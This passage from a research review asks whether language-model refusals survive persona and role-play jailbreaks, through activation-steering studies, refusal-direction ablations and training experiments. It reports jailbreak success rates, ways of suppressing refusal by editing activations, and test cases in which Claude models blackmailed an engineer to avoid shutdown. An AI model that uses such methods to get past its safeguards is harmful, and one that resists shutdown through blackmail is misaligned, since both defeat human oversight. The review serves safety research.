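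The same experiments give a reason for caution about treating this resistance as a safeguard beneath the persona. One of the false beliefs was that eating laundry detergent pods is safe. The model rarely expressed this belief when the system message just said it was Qwen3, but did so more often when the message told it to role-play as Qwen3. The instruction to role-play therefore weakened the resistance in this case, even though the role was the model's usual persona.

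The harmful beliefs may also have been less plausible than the harmless ones, and at least one harmless belief failed to take hold. Overall, the researchers think Qwen3-32B is mostly well described as just being its persona, though it shows some signs of predicting that persona instead. Neither being the persona nor predicting it requires safety behavior independent of character.

### Why a layer would protect only some categories

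Even if one of these mechanisms exists, leakage alone doesn't explain why some refusals survive and others fail. Suppose a villain starts with a refusal margin of −2 in two categories, refusal training adds 10 to the assistant's margin in one and 6 in the other, and half of each gain leaks to the villain. The villain then refuses 95% of requests in the first category and 73% in the second. Because the same fraction leaks in both categories, the whole difference comes from how much the training strengthened the assistant's refusals, which could easily be due to coverage.

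A content filter could protect some categories and not others if it had learned to recognize only certain kinds of harm. But it would have learned this from its training data, so differences in training coverage could again explain why some categories are protected and others are not.

A more distinctive prediction of the underlying-preference explanation is that refusals should be most robust for the tasks a model most avoids. Researchers could use Gilg and colleagues' method to offer a model pairs of harmful tasks and score each category by how often the model avoids it. They could then test whether these scores predict how well refusals hold under a persona prompt. A correlation alone would be weak evidence, because refusal training probably shapes both the choices and the refusals. The scores would need to predict robustness among categories that had received the same refusal training.

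## Where persona and refusal meet inside the model

If a refusal lies beneath the persona, it should survive changes to the model's internal representation of its character. Researchers can test this by altering the model's activations directly, since a model may follow a prompt only in part. Experiments on small open models suggest that a change of character can block refusals late in processing, after the model has registered that a request is harmful. Nobody has yet measured whether the blocking is equally strong for every kind of harm.

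### A compliance signal that blocks refusal

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model they found a direction in the activations, which they call the compliant persona, that separates answering freely from withholding information. They added this direction at one late layer while the model responded to 313 harmful requests. In other runs they added it and then removed it, either at the same layer or at a later one.

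| Condition | Llama: refused | Llama: harmful answer | Llama: neither | Qwen: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 69.0% |
| Signal added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 31.9% |
| Removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 67.1% |
| Removed two layers later | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% | 75.7% |
| Removed four layers later | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
| Random signal removed two layers later | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% | 32.3% |

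The return to 85.9% is better evidence than the return to 96.8%, which is close to guaranteed because removing a signal at the layer where it was added mostly cancels the addition. In the 85.9% case, the signal had passed through two more layers, and removing it still brought most refusals back, while removing a random signal at the same point did nothing. The activations must still have contained the information that the model should refuse. Zhong and Li conclude that the model computes the refusal as usual and the persona signal keeps it from being expressed.

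However, the experiment can't show that role-play works this way. The researchers added the signal at a late layer, so it could interfere only from that point on, whereas a persona prompt affects every layer.

As further evidence for a late gate, Zhong and Li report that strengthening the refusal direction at late layers brought back some of Llama's refusals (up to 65.5%), but strengthening it earlier did not (2.6%). After the early change, the safety classifiers counted 95.8% of the answers as harmful, while another judge found almost no harmful information in them, an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3. The early change probably damaged the answers in some other way, as the researchers suspect, so its failure to restore refusals is weak evidence about where the gate is.

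Llama's refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6% under the persona signal, but the model gave less harmful help than that fall suggests, because more than half of its answers were neither refusals nor harmful. Most of these were incoherent or off topic. The signal hadn't simply broken the model, since all 50 answers to harmless questions stayed coherent under it. Perhaps the tendency to comply and the blocked refusal interfered with each other, but nobody has tested this.

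This signal may represent willingness to answer more than a persona, because the instructions that define its "withholding" end come close to telling the model to refuse. Zhong and Li also found directions for traits such as evil and hostility and checked how they changed the model's tone, but they report refusal rates only for the compliant signal, even though adding the evil direction would have imitated a villain better.

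Cosine similarity measures how closely two signals align. It is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Between the compliant persona and the refusal direction, it was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Comparisons with a random direction gave values below 0.05 in size, so the overlap is real. The researchers argue from these small values that the persona signal can't work by cancelling refusal directly. This goes a little too far, because a strong enough signal could cancel a good part of the refusal even with a small overlap.

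### What distinguishes the refusals that survive

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* used ordinary prompts and compared the refusals that role-play reversed with those it didn't. The researchers took 920 harmful requests from two public sets and wrote a harmless version of each with the same topic and sentence form. They put both versions into four role-play prompts, each combining a professional persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer. Across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, average refusal rates on the two sets ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without role-play and from 0% to 10.4% with it.

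To see what had changed inside, the researchers took the difference in means between the harmful and harmless requests, as Arditi and colleagues did to find the refusal direction. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be this difference without role-play and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ the same difference with it. The share of the original harm signal that remains is then about

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \boldsymbol{\delta}, \mathbf{r} \rangle}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert^2},$$

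which is 1 if the signal is as strong as before and 0 if nothing is left of it in the original direction. They measured it at two places in the text, over the words of the request and at the marker that opens the model's answer.

| Model | At the request: reversed | At the request: kept | At the answer: reversed | At the answer: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
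| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

These figures are for the larger set of requests, in the last quarter of each model's layers. The harm signal at the request was about equally strong whether or not the model went on to refuse. By the start of the answer, more of the signal remained for the refusals that survived than for those that did not.

Even when a refusal survived the persona prompt, its harm signal arrived about 70% weaker. This fits better with a general weakening that some refusals withstand than with the prompt having no effect on those refusals. A safeguard that reads the request directly could still be unaffected, since the signal stayed strong at the request.

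These models process each token using only the text before it, so instructions that come after a request can't change the activations at the request. This explains part of the contrast between the request and the answer, but not why kept and reversed refusals differ at the answer, where the researchers measured both in the same position.

A more serious problem is that few refusals survived. Of the 457 requests that Llama refused without role-play, it still refused 4 under one role-play prompt and 64 under another. Qwen3-14B kept none of its refusals on either set. The gap between kept and reversed refusals persisted when the researchers excluded prompts under which few refusals survived. It also appeared in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which still refused 64.8% of requests under the one role-play prompt they tried. In that model, the remaining signal at the answer, averaged over all layers,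 was 0.17 for kept refusals and 0.07 for those that turned into harmful answers.

The ordinary prompts for Llama and Qwen also included a system message asking for a helpful assistant, but the role-play prompts did not, so some of the change may come from removing that message. However, Gemma had no system message in either condition, and its results look much the same.

The researchers then restored the missing part of the signal at the start of the answer. With the best settings, Llama again refused every request that it had stopped refusing under role-play, though the researchers had calculated the correction from those same requests. A related edit, meant to undo the effect of the scenario, raised Gemma's refusal rate on the harmless partner requests by 87.4 percentage points. These edits evidently can make a model refuse, but they don't reliably restore its ability to tell harmful requests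 from harmless ones.

The study doesn't sort its results by type of harm, so it's unclear whether more of the surviving refusals concerned weapons than fraud. The choice of role-play prompt changed the number of surviving refusals in Llama by a factor of 16. If the type of harm also matters, refusals of the same kinds of request should tend to survive under different prompts. The existing data would be enough to check this.

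Most of the effect came from the scenario and instructions rather than the character. In three of the models, a persona description alone raised the rate of harmful answers from 13.9% to 17.7%. The scenario and instructions without the persona raised it to 65.8%, and all three together raised it to 80.2%. So when a role-play attack succeeds, replacing the assistant with a character may be a fairly small part of the reason.

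### Distance from the assistant

Lu and colleagues looked for the assistant persona in the activations of three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for the default assistant and subtracted the average for all the characters the models had fully played. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it indicates how much the model is currently acting like the assistant.

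When given 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a harmful question, sampled from a collection that covers 44 categories of harm, the models answered harmfully between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end of the axis made harmful answers much rarer but produced few extra refusals. The models usually gave a harmless answer instead. For example, one model playing an eco-extremist was asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment. It suggested vandalism and cyberattacks before the push and a boycott after it.

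Much of the safety that returns with the assistant persona therefore takes forms other than refusal, and a study that counts only refusals would miss it. Zhong and Li's measurements are consistent with this. In their two models, the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and a version of the Assistant Axis was −0.12 and −0.06, so the two directions are nearly unrelated.

Lu and colleagues also tried holding a model near the assistant without pushing it further than necessary. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{v}$ the axis and $\tau$ a typical value for the assistant, they applied

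$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\,\min(\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v}\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

This raises the activation along the axis to $\tau$ when it falls below that value and otherwise leaves it unchanged. It cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of general ability. The remaining roughly 40% occurred even though the model was kept within the assistant's usual range on the axis. Either the assistant itself sometimes gives harmful help under these prompts, or the axis captures only part of what a persona prompt changes.

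The second possibility is probably at least part of the answer. In another test, a model answered an unrelated question in character and then received a harmful one. The further the model had moved from the assistant, the more often it gave a harmful answer, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52), so distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon did more harm. If leakage of the assistant's traits were the only protection, and the axis measured it well, the two should have been about equally safe. The new character's values evidently matter too, as the persona selection model would predict.

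The axis also seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. When Lu and colleagues applied it to two base models, their text shifted towards helpful human roles such as therapist and consultant. Some base models also have a working refusal direction, so early forms of both the persona and the refusals it affects may come from pretraining.

### The same question in other architectures

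All the findings so far come from transformers, which combine information from different parts of a text through a mechanism called attention. Some newer models carry information forward in a running state instead. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) asked whether such models represent refusal in the same way. They rotated the activation space of Llama-3.1-8B to align it with that of Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention, and used the rotation to transfer Llama's refusal direction. Removing the transferred direction from Falcon-Mamba raised the rate of harmful answers from 10.5% to 44.0%, about as much as removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction (41.5%). A random direction transferred in a similar way had no such effect.

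Refusal thus appears to be organized similarly in very different networks. But when the researchers strengthened Falcon-Mamba's refusal direction and tried three kinds of attack, role-play was harder to counter than the others.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the start of the answer | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Fictional framing | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| Persona role-play | 81.5% | 30.0% |

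In their main setup, a detector decided when to strengthen refusal. The success rate was the same, 30.0%, when they strengthened refusal on every prompt, so the detector missing persona prompts doesn't explain it. On the transformer Mistral-7B, strengthening refusal didn't help against persona role-play at all. Bosco and Srinivasan needed a second direction to counter it, and this remedy was specific to that attack. This fits Zhong and Li's view that something other than a weak refusal signal keeps the model from expressing the refusal.

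### Whether different harms share machinery

Role-play could affect categories of harmful requests unevenly if the network had a separate safeguard for each one. A persona prompt might then disable the safeguard against malicious software but leave the one against terrorism intact. Two studies looked for this kind of separation, one in the weights and one in the activations.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched for the weights that a model needs in order to write harmful answers. If $L$ is the model's loss on a set of such answers, then setting a weight $W$ to zero changes the loss by about

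$$\Delta L \approx -W\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}.$$

A large increase means that the weight was helping to produce the answers. The researchers set the most important of these weights to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. They needed to remove only 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers under attack became far less common. Most other abilities were nearly unchanged, although the models followed instructions less well and refused too often.

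The weights mattered across categories. When the researchers chose them using only requests for malicious software, the model also produced less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. The researchers had excluded requests that belonged to both the category used to choose the weights and the one used for testing, so shared requests can't explain this. The weights important for malicious software also overlapped substantially with those important for physical harm, and both sets had almost no overlap with the weights important for trivia questions.

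This result is only indirect evidence about refusal, because these weights produce harmful answers and do not refuse them. Orgad and colleagues could impair either refusal or harmful generation without impairing the other. A model could in principle use the same weights to write malicious software and hate speech but have separate mechanisms for refusing each. The result does show that different kinds of harm are related inside the network, which makes a fully separate safeguard for each one less likely.

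Alignment training also bears on the layered-character explanation. Orgad and colleagues repeated the procedure at each stage of training the smaller Olmo 3 model. After the demonstration stage, the procedure reduced harmful answers with little damage to other abilities, but mostly by making the model refuse, and it failed once they disabled refusal. From preference tuning onwards, it worked even with refusal disabled. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which follows instructions but had no explicit alignment training, showed no such separation between harmful answers and other abilities.

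Preference tuning therefore seems to change something deeper than refusal. But this change offers little protection, because aligned models whose weights the researchers had not altered still gave harmful answers under attack. Training had concentrated the ability to do harm in fewer weights, which makes that ability easier to remove but doesn't by itself stop the model from using it.

The closest evidence on differences between categories comes from Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*. (Theirs is a different group from the one that varied personality descriptions in Llama-2-7B.) They built 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests for each of 11 categories and calculated a harm direction $\mathbf{v}_c$ for each category $c$. From this they subtracted the part that lies along a general harm direction, $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_g$, which they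 had calculated from all categories together:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{v}}_c = \mathbf{v}_c - (\mathbf{v}_c \cdot \hat{\mathbf{v}}_g)\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}_g.$$

The remainder is specific to the category. If all harms worked through one common signal, the remainder should carry only the topic, and adding it to the activations for a harmless request shouldn't make the request seem harmful.

In all three models tested, the remainders for some categories affected whether the model judged a harmless request to be harmful. The effects were largest for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence, a category that includes terrorism. They were smaller for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy, and there was little or no effect for malicious software, fraud and the other categories. This order was very similar across the three models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

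Agreement among the three models was lower for refusal (0.59 to 0.80). In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate made the model judge harmless requests harmful 60.6 percentage points more often but induced refusals only 1.0% of the time. The remainder for illegal activity raised judgments of harm by only 5.1 points but induced refusals 7.1% of the time. Recognizing a kind of harm and refusing it are therefore partly separate, and the connection between them varies from model to model. Differences in refusal training could explain this variation, since the three models had similar pretraining text but different developers.

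The order for harm judgments resembles the results for Llama-2-7B, which refused many requests for terrorist content but complied with requests for malicious software. However, none of the models that Park, Jeong and colleagues studied played a character. A category with a weak remainder may also still have a strong harm signal. Malicious software, for example, might be such a typical harm that the general direction already captures nearly all of its signal. The researchers also gave every remainder the same strength when they added it, so the results don't show how strong these signals are in normal use.

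### One gate, different margins

These results are evidence against a safety layer beneath the persona in the two models that Zhong and Li studied. With the compliant signal added, Llama refused about 5 of 313 requests. If it had a separate safeguard for even one sizable category of request, it should have refused more, unless the safeguard produced incoherent text instead of refusals. However, editing activations is imprecise, and a strong enough signal might disable a real safety layer that no persona prompt could reach. Larger models may also be organized differently.

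A single gate could still produce uneven results. Suppose that the network combines a harm signal of strength $s_k$ for category $k$ with a gate $g$ that depends on the current character, so that the refusal margin is

$$m_k = g\,s_k - \theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the strength needed to make refusal as likely as not. Take $\theta = 4$ and two categories with signals of 12 and 8. For the assistant, $g = 1$ and the margins are 8 and 4, so the model refuses nearly everything in both. If a villain's persona halves the gate, the margins become 2 and 0, and the model refuses 88% of requests in one category and 50% in the other. Both refusals pass through the same gate, and neither lies beneath the persona.

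In this model, the larger margin loses more than the smaller one (6 against 4), whereas in the earlier examples a persona prompt subtracted the same amount from every margin. The numbers are invented, but the difference can be tested. The attack results from Maple and colleagues gave some indication of this pattern, since violent crimes started with a larger margin than hate and lost more of it.

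The layered-character explanation requires each category to have its own gate, $g_k$, which stays close to 1 for protected categories whatever character the model plays. A larger share of the harm signal got through for kept refusals than for reversed ones, but this doesn't show that the gate depends on category, because the researchers grouped the requests by outcome. If the gate varied at random from one request to the next, the model would still refuse the requests where it happened to stay more open, so the kept group would show a stronger signal even if category made no difference.

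None of these studies reports how much of each harm category's refusal margin a given persona removes, although the data probably exist for some of them. Lu and colleagues combined 2,750 opening exchanges, covering 275 roles, with each of 440 harmful questions from a collection already sorted into categories, then pooled the resulting answers, about 1.2 million in all. Sorting those answers by category and role would show whether some kinds of harm stay rare even when the character is a demon, though the analysis would have to separate harmful answers from refusals and harmless redirection.

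Zhong and Li's requests could also be sorted by category, but their persona signal was so strong that Llama refused almost none of them. A weaker signal that left the model refusing perhaps half the time would make differences between categories much easier to see.

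## Training experiments that vary coverage or character

The coverage and layered-character explanations both make predictions about training, so a good way to test them is to train models on different data and compare the results. In five experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers did part of this by controlling which requests a model learned to refuse, or what character and reasons came with the refusals.

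### Refusals in a category with no examples

The strictest form of the coverage explanation treats each category of harm separately. A model would refuse to help with weapons only because it was trained on refusals of requests about weapons. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim on a model with no refusal training.

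Researchers trained the base model Mistral-7B on ordinary instructions. The resulting helpful-only model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 requests selected from HarmBench. They then trained copies of this model on 1,000 examples each, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half safe answers to harmful requests.

The safe answers came from constitutional AI. The helpful-only model answers a harmful request, and a second model criticizes the answer against a written list of principles, the constitution, and rewrites it. After three rounds, the original request and the final answer become a training example. The researchers wrote four constitutions. The consequentialist one bases judgments of acts on their outcomes, the deontological one on duties and prohibitions, and the virtue one on excellence of character. Under the subordinate one, the assistant should serve humans and let them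 choose the goals.

For each constitution, the researchers trained three models, each with 500 safety examples. The broad model's examples covered many kinds of harm, while one narrow model's examples were all about harassment and the other's were all about illegal acts. To keep one category entirely out of each narrow dataset, the researchers used Claude and Gemini to search the harassment requests for chemical or biological content and the illegal-act requests for misinformation. They found and removed 2 of 700 harassment requests, and found no misinformation in the illegal-act requests.

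The table gives the share of harmful answers, averaged over the four constitutions.

| Test category | Helpful-only model | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 98% | 10% | 39% | 9% |
| Cybercrime | 89% | 12% | 32% | 15% |
| Harassment | 86% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Illegal acts | 93% | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| Misinformation | 91% | 9% | 27% | 20% |
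| Other harms, such as dangerous advice | 96% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| All requests | 92% | 9% | 25% | 13% |

The models trained only on harassment had seen no refusals about chemical or biological harm, yet their rate of harmful answers in that category fell from 98% to 39%. Training on illegal acts reduced the rate for misinformation from 91% to 20%. Even the worst narrow model, trained on harassment examples under the subordinate constitution, answered harmfully 35.8% of the time overall, about 56 percentage points less than the helpful-only model. The strict, category-by-category version of the coverage explanation is therefore wrong, at least for plain requests to this model.

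Broad training still did better. It raised the log-odds margin for safe answers about chemical and biological harm by 5.9. Training on harassment alone raised it by 4.1, about 70% as much, without any examples from that category. For misinformation, training on illegal acts gave about 80% of the improvement from broad training. In the simulation with HarmBench described earlier, protection also transferred only in part.

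The missing part could make a larger difference in role-play than it does in these percentages. The average margin for chemical and biological requests was 0.4 after harassment training and 2.2 after broad training. If a persona prompt lowered both margins by 2, the rate of safe answers would fall to about 17% after harassment training and 55% after broad training.

These results also don't fit the simplest form of the persona selection model, in which a few refusals of any kind establish a careful assistant. Models trained on 500 refusals of harassment were still about four times as likely as the broadly trained models to give harmful answers about chemical and biological harm.

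Training on examples of illegal acts also gave better protection than training on harassment in most categories, presumably because many other harms are illegal. For chemical and biological requests, it did slightly better than broad training. This isn't clean evidence of transfer, because the researchers had removed only misinformation from the illegal requests, and one of the chemical and biological test questions is about where to buy party drugs.

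### The same requests with different ethics

The four constitutions also provide a test of character, because the researchers used the same harmful requests for all of them. The broad model trained with the virtue constitution answered harmfully 4.4% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the one trained with the subordinate constitution. Since the number and variety of the requests were identical, this difference must come from what the training answers said. Perhaps an assistant that leaves the choice of goals to the user has less reason to refuse a bad one.

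Del Pinal and colleagues also gave the models 360 statements about ethics and asked whether they would say them. The helpful-only model gave a deontologist's answer 63% of the time and a utilitarian's answer 61% of the time. After training on harassment examples with the deontological constitution, these figures were 96% and 35%. With the consequentialist constitution, they were 32% and 84%. The training included only harassment requests and ordinary helpful tasks, so the models seem to have learned something about what kind of person would refuse in that way, as the persona selection model predicts.

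However, the models may simply have picked up ethical vocabulary along with the refusals, since the training answers state their ethics openly, with phrases about inviolable dignity or the greater wellbeing. The virtue constitution results don't settle this, because the helpful-only model already agreed with 93% of the statements about virtue.

Neither test includes harmless requests that look dangerous, so some of the improvement may be general reluctance to answer, though the 500 helpful examples should have limited this. There were also no persona prompts, so it is unclear whether the refusals that came from another category would fail first in role-play.

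### Personality statements in place of refusals

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes Latent Personality Alignment, a training method that uses no harmful requests. The model instead learns to disagree with 66 short statements from a public collection of personality questionnaires. The statements, such as "I hold a grudge" and "I shirk my duties", describe someone careless, disagreeable or emotionally unstable.

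Ordinary training on 66 sentences would probably change little. The researchers therefore disturbed the model's activations while it answered, a technique called latent adversarial training. If $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's activation for a statement $x$, $y$ the answer that disagrees, and $\delta$ the disturbance, training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x) + \delta,\; y\big),$$

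where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. The inner step finds the disturbance that pushes the model hardest towards agreeing that it holds grudges. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model disagrees anyway.

After 30 rounds, which took minutes on a single graphics processor, attack success on Qwen3-8B was at or near zero for plain HarmBench requests and for five kinds of attack. Scores on general tests hardly changed. For comparison, the researchers used the same technique to train another copy on 4,947 harmful requests paired with refusals, plus 165,297 harmless examples to preserve its abilities. That copy needed 100 rounds to reduce attack success on plain requests to about 5%.

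The researchers also checked for general reluctance to answer. On 1,000 harmless prompts that look alarming, the original Qwen3-8B refused 53%, the model trained on personality statements 66%, and the model trained on harmful requests 99%. Personality training therefore made the model less helpful on these prompts, but general reluctance explains much less of its safety than it does for the model trained on harmful requests.

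The training instructions did mention refusal once, saying that the model could decline a question that conflicted with its values and giving it a sentence to use. When the researchers removed this and trained again, the attack success rate on plain requests was still only 4%.

This may be weaker evidence for character over coverage than it looks. No category of harm had any examples, but Qwen3-8B had already been through its developer's safety training. The personality statements may only have stabilized refusals that the model already had, and those refusals could have come from ordinary coverage.

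Merzouk and colleagues address this with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with much less safety training. It answered 79% of plain harmful requests before the personality training and 33% after eight rounds. The training did more than stabilize the refusals Mistral already gave, because the model now declined many requests it used to answer. However, Mistral may already have had a refusal mechanism that was rarely active, as some base models do, and the personality training could have strengthened it. Repeating the experiment on a helpful-only model, such as the one Del Pinal and colleagues made, would be a harder test.

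The Mistral results are also odd because, after training, three of the attacks succeeded far less often than plain requests, only 1% to 3% of the time. Before training, attacks and plain requests had worked about equally well. The training may have changed how the model handles strange or altered text more than its willingness to do harm.

The experiments that varied the statements raise more doubt about whether character explains the refusals. The researchers trained one version to give the reverse answers, so that it agreed with statements such as "I insult people" and disagreed with kind ones. They trained another on randomly shuffled answers and a third on traits unrelated to safety, such as an interest in art. All three versions could also reach an attack success rate of 5% or less on plain requests.

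If a model trained to describe itself as unkind also stops giving harmful answers, good character can't be the whole reason. The reversed, shuffled and irrelevant versions differed from the main one in how much they damaged the model. At the same level of safety, the main version scored at least 19% better than they did on a test of general knowledge. A model that has lost much of its ability will give few useful answers of any kind, including harmful ones. The right traits seem to have let the model become safe before it lost that much ability, which is valuable but doesn't show that good character produces refusals.

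### The same refusals with and without a role

A fairer comparison would keep the harmful requests in the training data and change only the character of whoever refuses them. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*. They had a large model invent a kind, honest and upright fictional character, then write that character's answers to personality and values questionnaires and to a set of everyday scenarios. They added the character's refusals of 240 harmful requests and trained smaller models on all of this. The character's description was not in the training data, so the models had to infer the character from the answers.

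The comparison models were trained on the same 240 harmful requests, but with refusals written in no particular character. General conversations replaced the questionnaires and scenarios so that both datasets had almost exactly the same number of tokens. The next table shows attack success averaged over five tests, and separately for the test closest to role-play, whose attack prompts include some that tell the model to play a character without rules.

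| Model | All tests: ordinary refusals | All tests: safe role | Role-play style: ordinary refusals | Role-play style: safe role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 7.7% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 15.3% | 8.7% | 30.1% | 13.7% |
| LRC-4B | 22.2% | 18.8% | 59.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.1% | 14.4% | 26.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 20.6% | 21.9% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.9% | 3.5% | 1.3% | 7.2% |

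The first four are base models, and three of them benefited from the role. The two models that were already assistants did slightly worse with it. Pang and colleagues suggest that an assistant already has a settled way of behaving that the new role has to displace. If so, teaching a character may work best before a model has one, and these gains may not carry over to released assistants.

Comparing the role-play results with those for plain requests from the same collection gives a rough check of whether safe-role training made refusals more resistant to a change of character or only more likely to begin with. On plain requests, Llama answered harmfully 1.75% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 0.70% after safe-role training. Under role-play, its log-odds of a safe answer fell by 3.2 after ordinary training and 3.1 after safe-role training. For Gemma, the drops were 0.8 and 0.7.

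In both models, the safe role started with an advantage of about 1 and lost about as much under attack as ordinary refusals did. We would expect this from a larger margin. If the role had prevented another character from affecting refusals, its drop should have been much smaller. But the plain figures correspond to only five and two harmful answers out of 285, so the starting margins are very uncertain.

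The safe role had a clearer advantage when the tester started the model's answer with agreeable words. Attack success on Llama was then 42.6% with ordinary refusals and 16.5% with the safe role. Even on Qwen2.5-3B, where the role had no average benefit in the main tests, attack success fell from 41.3% to 19.6%. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct again did worse with the role, with attack success rising from 17.2% to 28.6%. Ordinary refusal training seems to affect mainly the first few words of an answer, while the role affected more of what followed.

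Pang and colleagues also left about half of the harm domains out of training. They measured attack success with the supplied opening, then divided the rate in the unseen domains by the rate in the trained domains. For Qwen2.5-3B on one set of requests, the ratio was 0.86 with ordinary refusals and 0.55 with the safe role. They take the lower ratio as a sign of better transfer.

But both ratios are below 1, so attacks worked less well in the domains with no training examples. Those domains may just have been easier to defend, and the researchers don't give the untrained model's ratio, which would show whether they were. Still, like the results from Del Pinal and colleagues, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that training protects only the category it covers.

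The safe role also made models less likely to refuse harmless questions. Llama fully answered 54% of the harmless questions in XSTest, compared with 30% after ordinary refusal training. Both rates are too low for a satisfactory assistant.

It is less certain whether the models took on a character. The researchers gave each model a separate personality questionnaire and scored its answers by entropy, which is lower when answers are more consistent. Gemma's score barely moved, from 1.04 to 1.00, although the model became very safe. Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 1.15 to 0.73, but on the main tests the model was no safer than the version with ordinary refusals.

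A supporter of the coverage explanation could also count the questionnaires and scenarios as extra coverage, because they are full of moral choices and the general conversations in the comparison data presumably are not. The refusals in character give moral reasons too. The experiment therefore shows that something in this mixture helps some base models, but it can't separate the effect of the role from the effects of the reasons and the variety of moral situations.

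### Teaching reasons instead of actions

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of reasons more directly in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly when acting on their own in fictional dilemmas, and the researchers were trying to fix this. In one scenario, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. This is different from refusing a user's harmful request, so the results bear only indirectly on refusals.

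The researchers generated about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, with answers in which the assistant did not take the bad option. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on them reduced the rate of bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. Training on new answers in which the assistant also discussed its ethics and values reduced it to about 3%. When they repeated some of these comparisons with exactly 8,000 conversations in each dataset, they got similar results, so the difference didn't come from the number of examples.

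A third dataset, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, was less like the test. Training on 3 million tokens of it worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the best test-like data. The resulting model also behaved best on a separate, broader audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

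These results show that two datasets can have the same number of examples, the same kinds of situation and the same good outcome, yet one can leave five times as much bad behavior as the other. An experiment that matches categories only by the number and framing of their refusals could therefore miss an important difference if the refusals in one category include reasons and those in another don't.

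Bad behavior in the dilemmas also fell substantially when Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to existing training conversations and varied the system messages, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. This is a coverage effect in the sense used here, because the requests stayed the same and only their setting changed. Anthropic's ordinary safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the dilemmas required the model to use software tools. *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, attributes most of the problem to this gap.

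In one of their tests, which resembles a persona prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers think that, outside the trained Claude character, the model falls back on pretraining text about how AIs behave, much of which is science fiction. At least some of the model's good behavior therefore depended on the assistant persona rather than on a safeguard beneath it. A new name is only a small change of character, so a full villain persona might have had a larger effect.

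If the fallback is the problem, improving it should help every character. The researchers trained base models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. It would be useful to know whether this training also narrows the gap between Claude and AIs with other names.

Not all alignment training generalizes well. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas similar to the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

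The researchers also tried many versions of their datasets and recommend the ones that worked, so we can't tell from their best results what to expect from a typical attempt. This is a reason not to assume that a trait trained into the assistant will also appear under a persona prompt, which is a new context and may be very different from those in training.

### Refusing to do arithmetic

All the refusals discussed so far concern acts that ordinary text condemns, or rest on values that it praises. To see what refusal training does by itself, researchers can use a topic that nobody objects to. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Jailbreak Tax*, though their aim was to measure how attacks affect answer quality, which is easier when the questions are harmless and have known solutions.

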